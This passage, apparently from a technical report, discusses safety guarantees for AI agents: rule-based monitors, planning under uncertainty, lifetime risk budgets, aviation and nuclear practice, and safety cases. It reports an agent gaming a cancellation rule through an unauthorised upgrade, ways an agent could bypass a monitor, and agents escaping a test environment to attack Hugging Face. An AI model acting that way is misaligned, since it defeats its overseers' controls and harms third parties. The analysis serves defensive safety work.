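An agent can also do harm through calls that the rules permit. The database rule protects the original until a copy has passed verification, but it doesn't prevent the agent from deleting the original and then the copy. In one airline task, an unprotected agent upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, which He and colleagues call an unintended workaround. Their cancellation rule accepts any booking that an earlier lookup showed as business class, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and confirmed that no flight had departed could apparently still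 cancel it under the published rules.

Untruthful content also passes. SOTERIA's rules for e-mail require only a subject, a text and a recipient's address containing "@", so a message telling the customer that the database has moved would pass even if it hadn't. The operator could require a successful move before any such message, but a monitor can only check the kinds of statements that someone has written rules for.

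Bensalem and colleagues add that some facts become available only after a plan has passed the check against its rules. In their example, a care robot has a permissible plan to visit three rooms, but one of them turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure. They conclude that no check at a single stage can be enough. This limitation applies fully to a monitor that reads only the user's instructions and the policy. A monitor that also looks up the current state before each call avoids part of the problem, as the checks on database state in *Reason Less, Verify More* do.

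The proof also relies on a *boundary assumption*, that every effect the agent can have passes through the monitor. Solko-Breslin and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can't bypass or disable the monitor or change its rules. The assumption is hard to meet for agents that write and run their own programs, because a single call that starts a program can have effects the monitor doesn't recognise. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach real organisations, so a boundary assumption was false in those tests.

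Changes made by other people don't pass through the monitor either. If customers add records to the old database after the verification, the deletion destroys those records, even though the agent's logged calls comply with the rule. The operator can prevent this by making the old database read-only before the verification and adding that step to the rule. To keep the agent from bypassing the monitor, the server should accept deletions only from the monitor's account, and the agent must have no way to use that account directly. The server then rejects any deletion request the agent sends by a route nobody anticipated.

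## Counting what a strict guarantee costs

A strict guarantee may require more time or money, or leave tasks unfinished. With SOTERIA's monitor, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 broke no rules on the longer Toolathlon tasks but completed fewer of them. An operator can weigh these losses against the harm that the guarantee prevents, but sometimes no plan meets the guarantee, whatever the operator is willing to give up.

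### When every option can end badly

Suppose the operator has no engineer and no backup, the verification step has the bug described earlier, and the old server has a 0.05% chance (also an invented figure) of destroying the data in any week. Every possible first action, whether overwriting, copying or waiting, now has "lost" in its outcome set, so no policy can keep the data safe under every outcome.

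Requiring a guarantee over all outcomes rules out all three options, so it gives the operator no reason to prefer one. The options differ in how likely they are to lose the data. Overwriting loses it 0.1% of the time, copying until it works about 0.01%, and leaving the database where it is for a year about 2.6%. A manager who refuses to approve any plan that could lose data is in practice choosing to wait, which is the most dangerous of the three.

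In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) criticise programs that compute controllers from worst-case requirements because they only return "unrealizable" when no controller can meet the requirement. They would prefer a controller that still succeeds whenever events allow it. Adding an assumption can make the requirement achievable, but the system may then do anything once the assumption fails. In their example, a flight control system that has to work only while fewer than 100 planes arrive at once is free to stop serving planes altogether when more arrive, even though it might have coped with far more than 100 if they didn't all signal an emergency at the same time.

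Bloem and colleagues also describe a method by Li and colleagues in which a human operator takes over cases the controller cannot handle. The controller tracks whether events are following the course that would make it fail, and warns the operator a set number of steps before a failure could happen, rather than whenever failure is possible.

*FONDANT* has a fallback that needs neither a human nor probabilities, the *best-effort* policy. One policy strictly dominates another if it reaches the goal in every case where the other does, and in at least one more. A case specifies how every action would turn out at every point in the run. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it, and every problem has such a policy. To build one, the planner follows an all-outcomes plan from every state that has one, and from the remaining states it follows a plan that reaches the goal under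 at least some outcomes.

For the database without an engineer, waiting forever is not a best-effort policy, because copying succeeds in some cases and waiting succeeds in none. Overwriting and copying are both best-effort policies because neither dominates the other: in some cases the overwrite would succeed and every copy would fail, and in others the reverse is true. Best effort therefore rules out waiting forever, but it doesn't distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

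The share of problems with no all-outcomes plan depends on how researchers chose the problems. In the tests of FONDANT, nine of 222 problems (4%) had none, but the researchers took those problems from earlier tests of planners that look for such plans. Kolobov and colleagues tested a penalty for failure on 21 problems, most of which had no all-outcomes plan because they contained dead ends that no policy could be certain to avoid. Neither collection is a sample of real jobs. The share also depends on which outcomes the designer includes, as in the tyre-changing problems that became solvable when researchers deleted the outcome in which a tyre change fails.

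### Where ordinary replanning is enough

A guarantee is also not worth having if an agent without one would do just as well. The simplest such agent is a *replanner*, which plans as if each action had a single result and plans again whenever something else happens. Geffner and Geffner (2018), in *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*, recount that the replanner FF-Replan did best in the first competition for planning in MDPs. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, argued that the competition's problems seldom contained dead ends that a careful agent could avoid.

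The blogger treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises their conditions for a problem on which replanning does worse than planning with probabilities. The problem must have more than one route to the goal, and the agent's choices, not just luck, must influence which one it takes. It must also have a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing a different action, when either action might still lead to the goal. Stacking blocks fails the last condition because an agent that drops a block can pick it up again, so a replanner does well at it.

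Little and Thiebaux give the example of someone stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help always works, while climbing down alone has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A replanner that keeps only the most likely result of each action ignores the chance of a fall and chooses to climb because that plan is shorter. A second version treats every result as something the agent can choose, and it also climbs. A third gives each result a cost of −ln *p*, where *p* is its probability. Climbing then has a cost of 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, so this version calls for help.

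Even the third version makes mistakes on other problems, because it scores a single path instead of the total chance of success. Suppose one action has ten equally likely results that all lead to the goal, and another has a 50% chance of reaching the goal and a 50% chance of death. Each of the first action's ten paths has a cost of 2.3, and the second action's successful path has a cost of 0.69, so the planner chooses the second action.

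In the original database example, a replanner that considers only the most likely results and minimises time will choose to overwrite, and in one job in a thousand it will have nothing left to replan with. If copying were the only method, the same replanner would copy until it succeeded, as would a planner looking for a plan that succeeds with probability one. In that case, a guarantee would add little except a latest finishing time.

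Geffner and Geffner point out that avoidable dead ends harm only replanners that act while they plan. A planner that finishes its plan before the agent starts can back out of a dead end and try something else, so its mistakes only use up computing time. In their example, a car with room for one spare tyre can take either of two roads. The short road has spares everywhere except at the last three places, and the much longer one has them everywhere. There are exponentially many ways to move spares around on the short road, and all of them look promising to a planner that ignores bad luck, so it may have to reject a huge number of them before it tries the long road. The guarantee also makes the driver take the longer road even on days when no tyre goes flat.

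### Covering fewer failures at once

*Conservatism* is the performance that an operator gives up because a guarantee covers events that are unlikely or impossible. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, show how to adjust it in linear programs whose uncertain coefficients each lie in a known range. The planner picks a number Γ and requires each constraint to hold as long as at most Γ of its uncertain coefficients take their worst values. The price of robustness is the performance lost compared with a plan that ignores the uncertainty.

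The same idea applies to a schedule. Suppose the operator has a 120-hour maintenance window, enough for 40 attempts to copy a database, and each attempt independently fails 10% of the time. If the operator schedules 32 databases, all of them will move in time if at most eight attempts fail.

| Failed attempts covered | Databases scheduled | Chance that some don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 98.5% |
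| 4 | 36 | 37% |
| 8 | 32 | 1.5% |
| 12 | 28 | 0.009% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% |

Allowing for twelve failures instead of eight means scheduling four fewer databases, and it lowers the chance of running over from 1 in 65 to about 1 in 11,000. Allowing for all 40 attempts to fail means scheduling no databases, although the chance of 40 failures is 10⁻⁴⁰.

Bertsimas and Sim prove a general bound for errors that are independent and equally likely to go either way. If a constraint has *n* uncertain numbers, the chance that the solution breaks it is at most

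e^(−Γ²/2*n*).

To keep that chance below 1%, the planner has to cover about 43 simultaneous worst cases out of 200, but only about 430 out of 20,000. The share falls from 21% to 2% because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the errors share a cause, the bound doesn't apply. For example, a network fault that stops every copy makes 40 failures as likely as one, and a schedule that allows for twelve doesn't protect against it.

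### When every state is at its worst

The same question arises in robust MDPs at each step of a run. The standard assumption, called *rectangularity*, is that every state can be at its worst at once. The earlier example of a job with one faulty component out of two showed that this assumption can nearly double the estimated risk, and the gap can grow with the number of steps.

Suppose moving a large database takes 20 steps. The estimated chance of losing data is 0.1% at each step, but the operator can't exclude a rate as high as 0.5%. With the estimated rates, the total risk is 2.0%. With the worst rate at every step, it is 9.5%, and an operator with a 5% limit would reject the job. If the rate can exceed the estimate at no more than three steps, the total risk is at most 3.2%, and the operator would accept it.

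Planners assume rectangularity largely because it makes the computation easy, as they can find the worst probabilities for each state separately and work backwards. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) show in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is NP-hard in general when the uncertainties in different states are linked.

Some kinds of link are manageable. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) limits the number of times the probabilities can deviate from their estimates, much as Bertsimas and Sim do for linear programs. The planner can add the number of remaining deviations to the state, like the count of failed copies. With a limit of three, this makes the model four times as large. Raskin and Sankur instead use a short list of complete environments, and the agent can rule some out as it goes.

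A limit on deviations is an assumption about why the estimates might be wrong. If different teams measured the 20 steps separately, allowing for three bad estimates may be cautious. If all 20 steps depend on the same storage driver and the driver is faulty, the true risk is 9.5%, and a calculation that uses the limit understates it.

### A safe fallback makes the guarantee cheap

An agent that tries copying up to twice, then calls the engineer if both copies fail, has an all-outcomes guarantee without doing the whole job the slow way. If the agent may try *k* copies before it calls the engineer, the job takes at most 3*k* + 20 hours. On average, this takes 16.7 × 0.1ᵏ hours longer than retrying endlessly, because the agent needs the engineer only if all *k* copies fail.

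| Copies allowed | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 1 | 5 hours | 23 hours |
| 2 | 3.5 hours | 26 hours |
| 3 | 3.35 hours | 29 hours |
| no limit | 3.33 hours | no limit |

With a limit of two copies, the guarantee adds only the ten minutes per job calculated earlier, and the engineer works about 200 hours instead of 20,000 over 1,000 jobs. Allowing a third copy saves nine minutes on average but makes the latest finishing time three hours later, so a customer with a firm deadline would probably prefer a limit of two.

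The limit also bounds the delay if the operator's estimates are wrong. If copies succeed only half the time, the average rises to 9.5 hours, but no job takes longer than 26 hours, even if every copy fails.

This works because a failed copy leaves the database unharmed, so the engineer can still take over. Overwriting first and calling the engineer if something goes wrong gives no such guarantee, because the engineer can't restore data that no longer exists. In general, the fallback has to work from every state the method tried first can lead to.

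### Guaranteeing the worst case and improving the average

*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) studies how to choose, among policies that respect a limit under every outcome, one with a good average. In its example, a commuter must reach work within 60 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour in heavy traffic. Cycling reliably takes 45 minutes. The commuter can do better than cycling every day by trying the train and, after three delays in a row, going home to cycle instead. This takes at most 58 minutes (59 in a later account by the same researchers) and about 37.5 on average. The guarantee therefore adds about 4.5 minutes to the average driving time, whereas always cycling would add 12.

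*Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) explains how to compute such a policy. The planner includes the time already spent in each state. It then deletes every choice after which it can no longer guarantee meeting the deadline, and finds the policy with the lowest average time among the choices that remain.

For the database with a 26-hour deadline, the planner starts with the latest possible decision. After two failed copies, six hours have passed and the engineer would finish at exactly 26 hours. A third copy might fail and leave too little time for the engineer, so the planner rules it out. After one failed copy, calling the engineer takes 20 hours and copying again takes 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 5 hours on average, so the planner copies. At the start, copying takes 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5 hours on average, so the planner copies there too. This gives the policy with a limit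 of two copies, which strong planning does not find.

The computation becomes slow when the deadline is a large number. The planner needs at most 27 versions of each state when time is measured in hours, but about 94,000 when it is measured in seconds. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method can avoid this growth in every case.

They also study agents that run indefinitely and care about their average reward per step. For *K* steps, the agent follows the policy with the best average and adds up its rewards. If the total is too low, it then spends *L* steps following the policy with the best worst case to make up the loss. As *K* grows, the chance of needing to make up a loss falls exponentially, while *L* grows only polynomially. The agent can therefore get as close as it likes to the best average while keeping the guarantee, "almost for free" as they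 put it. This holds only in parts of the model where the agent can stay and still meet the worst-case guarantee.

The trick works only if later gains can offset losses. A server that runs slowly for an hour can catch up, but later good performance cannot restore a destroyed database. A designer therefore has to rule out irreversible harm under every outcome before averaging anything, for example by removing the actions that could cause it.

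Later researchers have replaced the requirement on average performance with a probabilistic one. In *Sure-Almost-Sure and Sure-Limit-Sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Gaba and Guha require one level of performance under every outcome and a higher level with probability 1. They measure performance over windows of limited length, because a policy can have a good long-run average despite bad stretches of any length. Deciding whether a policy can meet both requirements is in the same complexity class as deciding whether one can meet either requirement alone.

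Combining the requirements does change what an agent can achieve. In an ordinary MDP, an agent that can meet its performance goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also meet it with probability 1. Gaba and Guha show that this may no longer hold once they add an all-outcomes requirement. For example, suppose a database agent without an engineer must eventually stop trying under every outcome. With *k* attempts it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1ᵏ, which can be as close to 1 as the operator likes but never equal to it. Policies that get very close may also need a lot of memory, which for some of Gaba and Guha's models grows exponentially with the number of states.

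### Checking facts before refusing

Agents sometimes refuse safe actions because they lack the facts to show that the actions are safe. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) addresses agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. In the paper's example, an agent is about to delete a folder because it remembers that the folder holds only temporary files, but the folder may since have become shared.

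Before such an action, their program lists the possible situations, which they call worlds, and scores how badly each fits the evidence. It drops the worlds with the worst scores, using a threshold set on past cases with known answers so that the true world survives at least 95% of the time. It allows the action only if it is safe in every remaining world. Otherwise it looks for a harmless check that could rule out the worlds where the action is unsafe, such as looking up who owns the folder. If no check helps, it postpones the action, asks a person or gives up.

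If the true world is on the final list, an approved action is safe. The chance of approving an unsafe action is therefore at most the chance that the true world is missing, which is 5%. Akewar and Ranjan tested this in a simulator with ten runs of 4,000 cases each. Every case had three to six possible worlds and three possible actions.

| Checks allowed | Cases without an action | Tasks completed | Unsafe actions |
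|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.8% | 44.7% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 95.1% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 97.4% | 2.6% |

The program made an average of 0.55 checks per case when it could make up to two. An agent that acted on the most plausible world was unsafe in 41.2% of cases. An agent that checked a randomly chosen world before acting completed 95.2% of the tasks, but 4.8% of its actions were unsafe, so choosing the right check roughly halved the risk.

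Lowering the permitted risk from 5% to 1% cut unsafe actions to 0.6% and raised the average number of checks only to 0.68. Real agents are unlikely to gain so much safety from so few extra checks, because in the simulator every check gives a correct answer and the program has exact information about which actions are safe in each world. The result also depends on the initial list including the true world. When the researchers left it out in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, and the program still never declined to act.

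The risk limit also applies to each decision separately, as Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge. If each action has a 0.6% chance of being unsafe, an agent that takes 100 independent actions has a 45% chance of taking at least one unsafe action. Checks can recover most of what an agent loses by refusing, but a guarantee at this level is too weak for an agent that could destroy something irreplaceable.

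### Guarantees under competition

An agent's *competitiveness* is how close it comes to the usefulness and price of an agent built without the guarantee. It matters because customers choose between suppliers. Suppose one supplier's agent copies up to twice and then calls an engineer, while a rival's agent always overwrites. The first takes 3.5 hours on average and the second takes one. Customers notice the extra time in every job, but the rival loses a database only once in 1,000 jobs, so most customers never see the benefit of the slower method. The rival gains customers, and the careful supplier comes under pressure to drop the guarantee.

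A customer who knows the risk would pay for the slower agent if losing the database is worse than 2,500 hours of delay. The argument for dropping guarantees is therefore strongest when customers can't judge the risk, or when the harm falls on other people, since the rival's customer has little reason to care about that harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for developing dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the version introduced in February 2026 dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was a promise about the company's conduct and not a proof about an agent, but the pressure to weaken it is the same. A pause sets a developer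 back more when its rivals are close behind, and the new policy no longer requires one in that situation.

Competition doesn't always override safety. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, despite competing in a crowded market. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

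The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because caution and commercial interest may have coincided. Companies are reluctant to buy an agent that exceeds its authority, and an accident after release could cost OpenAI more than a delay. OpenAI was also responding to a fault its tests had found, whereas Anthropic's old pledge would have required a pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, even if tests had found no fault.

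## Choosing a guarantee for catastrophic, irreversible harm

The chance that an agent has caused an irreversible harm grows with every job it does, so a risk that is acceptable for one job may be far too high for an agent that runs for years. Suppose an agent maintains a company's only archive and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying it each night. The archive survives *N* nights with probability 0.9999ᴺ, so the chance of losing it is 31% in ten years and 97% in a century.

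### Risk that never stops

The same thing happens with any risk that stays above a fixed level. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the harm happens at step *k* if it has not happened before. The probability of getting through *N* steps unharmed is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ) ≤ e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)), with *n* = *N*,

because 1 − *x* is never greater than e^(−*x*). If every *p*ₖ is at least some fixed *p* > 0, the sum in the exponent is at least *N* × *p*, and the right-hand side approaches zero as *N* grows. Over an unlimited run the harm therefore happens with probability 1. Making *p* smaller only delays it.

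The steps need not be independent for the argument to hold, but the risk must persist. Suppose the archive agent's software has a 50% chance of containing a fault that causes the nightly risk, and that there is no risk without the fault. The chance of ever losing the archive is then 50%. Each night without a loss makes the fault slightly less likely, so *p*ₖ falls towards zero.

To keep the lifetime risk below a limit δ, an operator can give each step a share of δ and choose shares with a finite sum. One suitable choice gives step *k* the share δ/(*k*(*k* + 1)). Since 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the sum is

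δ × [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …] = δ.

If each step's probability of causing the harm is at most its share of δ, and the shares sum to at most δ, then by Boole's inequality the probability that the harm ever happens is at most δ. Over an unlimited number of steps, the shares must shrink fast enough to keep the sum within δ. If step *k* gets δ/*k*, the sum grows slowly but without limit. With δ at 1%, it reaches 14% after a million steps.

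With the faster schedule and a 1% budget, the archive agent may take a 0.5% risk on the first night, about one in a million on the hundredth and one in 100 million on the thousandth. No operator can make an agent safer that quickly, or confirm the improvement by testing, since showing that the risk is within one in 100 million takes about 300 million clean test runs. In practice, an operator can keep to the budget by letting the agent take fewer irreversible actions or by retiring it. If the agent stops after ten years, each night can have an equal share of the budget, about 1 in 365,000. Removing the possibility of harm is better still. An agent that can only read the archive uses none of the budget, as long as its permissions work as the operator believes.

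### One budget for many agents

A language-model agent can start other agents to help it, and these can start more, so nobody knows in advance how many will take dangerous actions. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a single risk budget for the whole tree of agents. An agent uses none of it while working in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't cause the harm in question. When an agent requests an irreversible action, or a permission that would allow one, a separate program called the governor sets an upper limit on the risk and deducts it from the budget. If too little is left, the governor refuses the request or asks for a narrower one. Each retry requires a new deduction.

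Let *H*ᵢ be the event that the *i*-th approved action causes a catastrophe, and *a*ᵢ the amount deducted for it. The governor must ensure that

Pr(*H*ᵢ | everything known before the approval) ≤ *a*ᵢ

and that the deductions never add up to more than δ. Averaging the first condition over everything that might have happened before the approval shows that Pr(*H*ᵢ) is at most the average of *a*ᵢ. By Boole's inequality, the probability of any catastrophe is then at most the average total deduction, and so at most δ. The tree can grow in any way, and the agents' failures may depend on each other.

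The governor deducts from the budget when it permits an action, not when an agent is created, so a parent agent can compare more candidates. In Wang's simulation, the budget was 5%, an action used 1%, and the parent chose the candidate with the highest score. If each new agent had to reserve 1%, the parent could compare at most five candidates. When only the chosen candidate used the budget, comparing 14 was best, and the average result after subtracting computing costs was 5.75% better. The candidates were random numbers with noisy scores, so the gain for real agents could be quite different.

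The condition on each deduction is hard to meet. Suppose half of all requests carry no risk and the other half carry 2%, and a checker that can't tell them apart reports 1% for each, which is right on average. If the parent agents settle the easy cases in the sandbox and pass on only the difficult ones, and those are the risky half, every approved request carries twice the risk that the governor deducts. Wang assumes valid limits and does not show how to obtain them, and obtaining them is the hardest part of the problem when the catastrophe is rare.

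Wang also calculates the risk when agents pass on dangerous permissions without a budget. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in the tree, assuming agents fail independently and the tree can grow without limit. The middle figure in the last column comes from Wang's approximation formula.

| Agents to which each agent passes its permissions, on average | Total risk if each agent's is 0.5% | Total risk if each agent's is 0.001% |
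|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

If each agent passes its permissions to an average of 0.6 others, the tree contains an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents with permissions, so the total risk is about 2.5 times the risk per agent. If the average is 1.4, there is a 51.1% chance that the tree never stops growing. An endless tree is certain to contain a catastrophe, so making each agent 500 times safer barely lowers the total risk. Real trees stop because money and time run out, but the calculation shows why an operator should limit how often agents pass on their permissions.

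The budget covers only one tree, so an operator who runs many trees needs a single budget for all of them.

### Precaution or probabilities

An operator who sets a risk budget accepts some probability of catastrophe, which defenders of worst-case reasoning consider wrong in at least some situations. Gardiner (2006) defends a limited precautionary principle based on John Rawls's conditions for using *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The conditions are that the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and has only other options that could lead to unacceptable results. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody can block an action by inventing a far-fetched disaster.

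The vendor's new command for moving databases, which nobody has run, meets these conditions if it would act on the only copy of the data. Its risk is unknown, finishing in a minute instead of three hours is a minor gain, the customer can't accept losing the data, and some commands do destroy data. Overwriting in place doesn't meet them, because its risk in the example is 0.1%.

Irreversibility also favours caution when the probabilities are known, as the economists Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974. Suppose the new command gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 100 if it destroys the data, which has a 0.5% chance of happening. Running it now is worth 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495 on average. If waiting a week reduces the value by 0.1 but reveals whether the command is safe, waiting is worth 0.995 − 0.1 = 0.895 on average. Someone maximising the average would therefore wait, because they can still run a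 safe command later but can't recover destroyed data.

Harsanyi (1975) argued against maximin with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago, which requires a flight that might crash. Someone who follows maximin would have to stay in New York, however safe flying is, and by the same logic could never cross a street. Rawls had written in 1974 that he did not intend the rule for small-scale choices. The traveller could also fly under Gardiner's conditions, since accident rates are well known and the better job matters a great deal.

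Harsanyi's objection still has some force after this reply, because deciding whether a threat is realistic requires at least a rough estimate of its probability. If a one-in-a-million threat counts and a one-in-a-billion threat doesn't, the rule has an unstated threshold. Maximin also doesn't help choose between options when all of them can end in the same catastrophe, as when waiting is itself dangerous.

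One argument for using probabilities is that they let operators compare safeguards and check the estimates later. Suppose an operator can afford either an extra backup, which lowers the annual risk of losing its archive from 0.1% to 0.02%, or a faster alarm, which lowers it to 0.07%. These estimates favor the backup, whereas a list of possible outcomes can't distinguish the two options because it includes losing the archive in both cases. If many similar operators record their losses, they can find out whether the 0.1% estimate was right.

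They can't check probabilities this way for the rarest harms, where the estimates are weakest. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended with the loss of the shuttle and its crew.

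Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) pointed out that an analysis can be much more likely to contain an error than the event whose risk it estimates is to occur. Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then at least 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

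Worst-case guarantees have a similar weakness, since an outcome missing from the list of possible outcomes makes them false. But an operator can sometimes obtain one by changing the system so that the probability estimate no longer matters. Checking that an agent's account has no permission to delete backups may take minutes, while establishing that an agent with that permission would misuse it less than once in a billion nights may take far longer. The case for a worst-case guarantee is therefore strongest where the operator can easily remove the dangerous action.

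### How aviation and nuclear engineering combine the two

European certification rules for large aircraft require both kinds of guarantee. A catastrophic failure must have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure, however improbable, may cause one. The first requirement is a chance constraint, and the second is a worst-case guarantee limited to single failures.

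The one-in-a-billion figure starts from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited the total to one in 10 million per hour. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion per hour. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 50,000 hours, a failure at this limit has about a 5% chance of ever happening to that type.

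Engineers can't confirm such a rate with test flights, so they calculate it from the measured failure rates of components and the independence of backups. For software, the guidance sets requirements for the development process instead of requiring a failure probability, and these are more demanding the worse the consequences of an error would be.

Choosing the right guarantee depends on classifying the consequences correctly. A flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on readings from a single sensor and contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had rated a failure of this system as less than catastrophic, so the single-failure rule did not apply to it.

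Nuclear engineers start from a fixed list of *design-basis accidents*, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe. The plant has to withstand each of them even if one safety component also fails. This is a worst-case guarantee, but only for the accidents on the list. In 2011, waves of about 14 metres struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, whose owner had prepared it for waves of about 6 metres.

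Probabilistic analysis helps find what the list omits. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chances of many sequences of failures and drew attention to small leaks, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved one. US regulators use a benchmark of about one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If 400 reactors all just met it, one such accident would be expected every 25 years on average. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the number of reactors as well as on the safety of each.

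### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose giving advanced AI the kind of guarantee that planners compute. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, needs a world model, a mathematical specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of covering every outcome, and the model may give ranges for unknown probabilities. SOTERIA already does something similar on a small scale for language-model agents that use a few well-described tools.

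Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. Dickson (2024) argued that a proof applies only to a description of the physical world, and that for many threats nobody has an accurate enough description. For example, engineers could probably prove that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list, but to prove that nothing it makes will ever harm a person, they would need a model of human biology. In a 2024 text on arguments for the safety of AI systems, Anthropic also called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible".

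Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to critics in 2025 that guaranteed safe AI doesn't need a model that predicts everything. The model only has to overstate the danger, and the guarantee can cover one well-defined use at a time. Advanced AI might also help to write the models and proofs. This is a good answer for narrow uses, such as controlling a power grid, where engineers already have good models. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, a model that overstates the danger would have to allow for almost any human reaction, so the guarantee would rule out almost all useful actions.

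The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025, in which researchers from many countries set out priorities for AI safety research, concludes that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about frontier systems, the most capable ones. It leaves open whether better methods will.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that the limit is permanent because no fixed formal verifier can certify every case in which an AI system obeys a policy, once the cases are complex enough. The complexity of a case is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of it. Suppose the verifier could prove that "case *x* obeys the policy and has complexity above *n*". A short program could search through all proofs until it found such a statement, and then print *x*. If *n* is large, that program would be shorter than *n*, which contradicts the statement.

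This proof shows less than Hasan claims. It rules out proving the combined statement, but only because of the part about complexity, which no safety inspector needs to prove. For many policies, a program can check each case directly, however complex the case is. For example, a monitor can confirm that a verification came before each deletion in a log of any length.

Rice's theorem of 1953 is a more relevant limit for agents that write and run their own code. It implies that no checker can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would ever delete a file. A checker can still avoid approving any harmful program by refusing every program it can't prove safe, but it will then reject some harmless ones.

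### Safety cases

A developer who has no proof that a system is safe can still set out the reasons for believing it is. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. A safety case can contain any of the guarantees discussed so far, and it is only as strong as the weakest step on which its conclusion depends. Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally support an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

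*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers start using safety cases, but warns that the methods are at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. Regulators and developers would also need enough skilled people to review the arguments.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal it is working towards, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

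*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. The team that wants to train a model writes the safety case, and someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. There must also be a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, invalidates the safety case.

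None of these rules sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. But the automatic pause works much like a worst-case rule, because it takes effect no matter how likely the alert is to be genuine. It helps only if the monitoring system detects the behaviour and the harm takes longer than the permitted response time. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

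The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that following all the guidelines would be a great improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Among other things, thezvi worries about the reliance on enumerating risks, which again raises the problem of the missing outcome. Thezvi also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would provide more evidence, since attempts are presumably more common than successes.

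OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. During research, the company wrote, it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", meaning it cannot fully rely on the model itself to act as people intend. It therefore trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out, to find gaps in the isolation. After its agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company concluded that isolation alone was not enough either.

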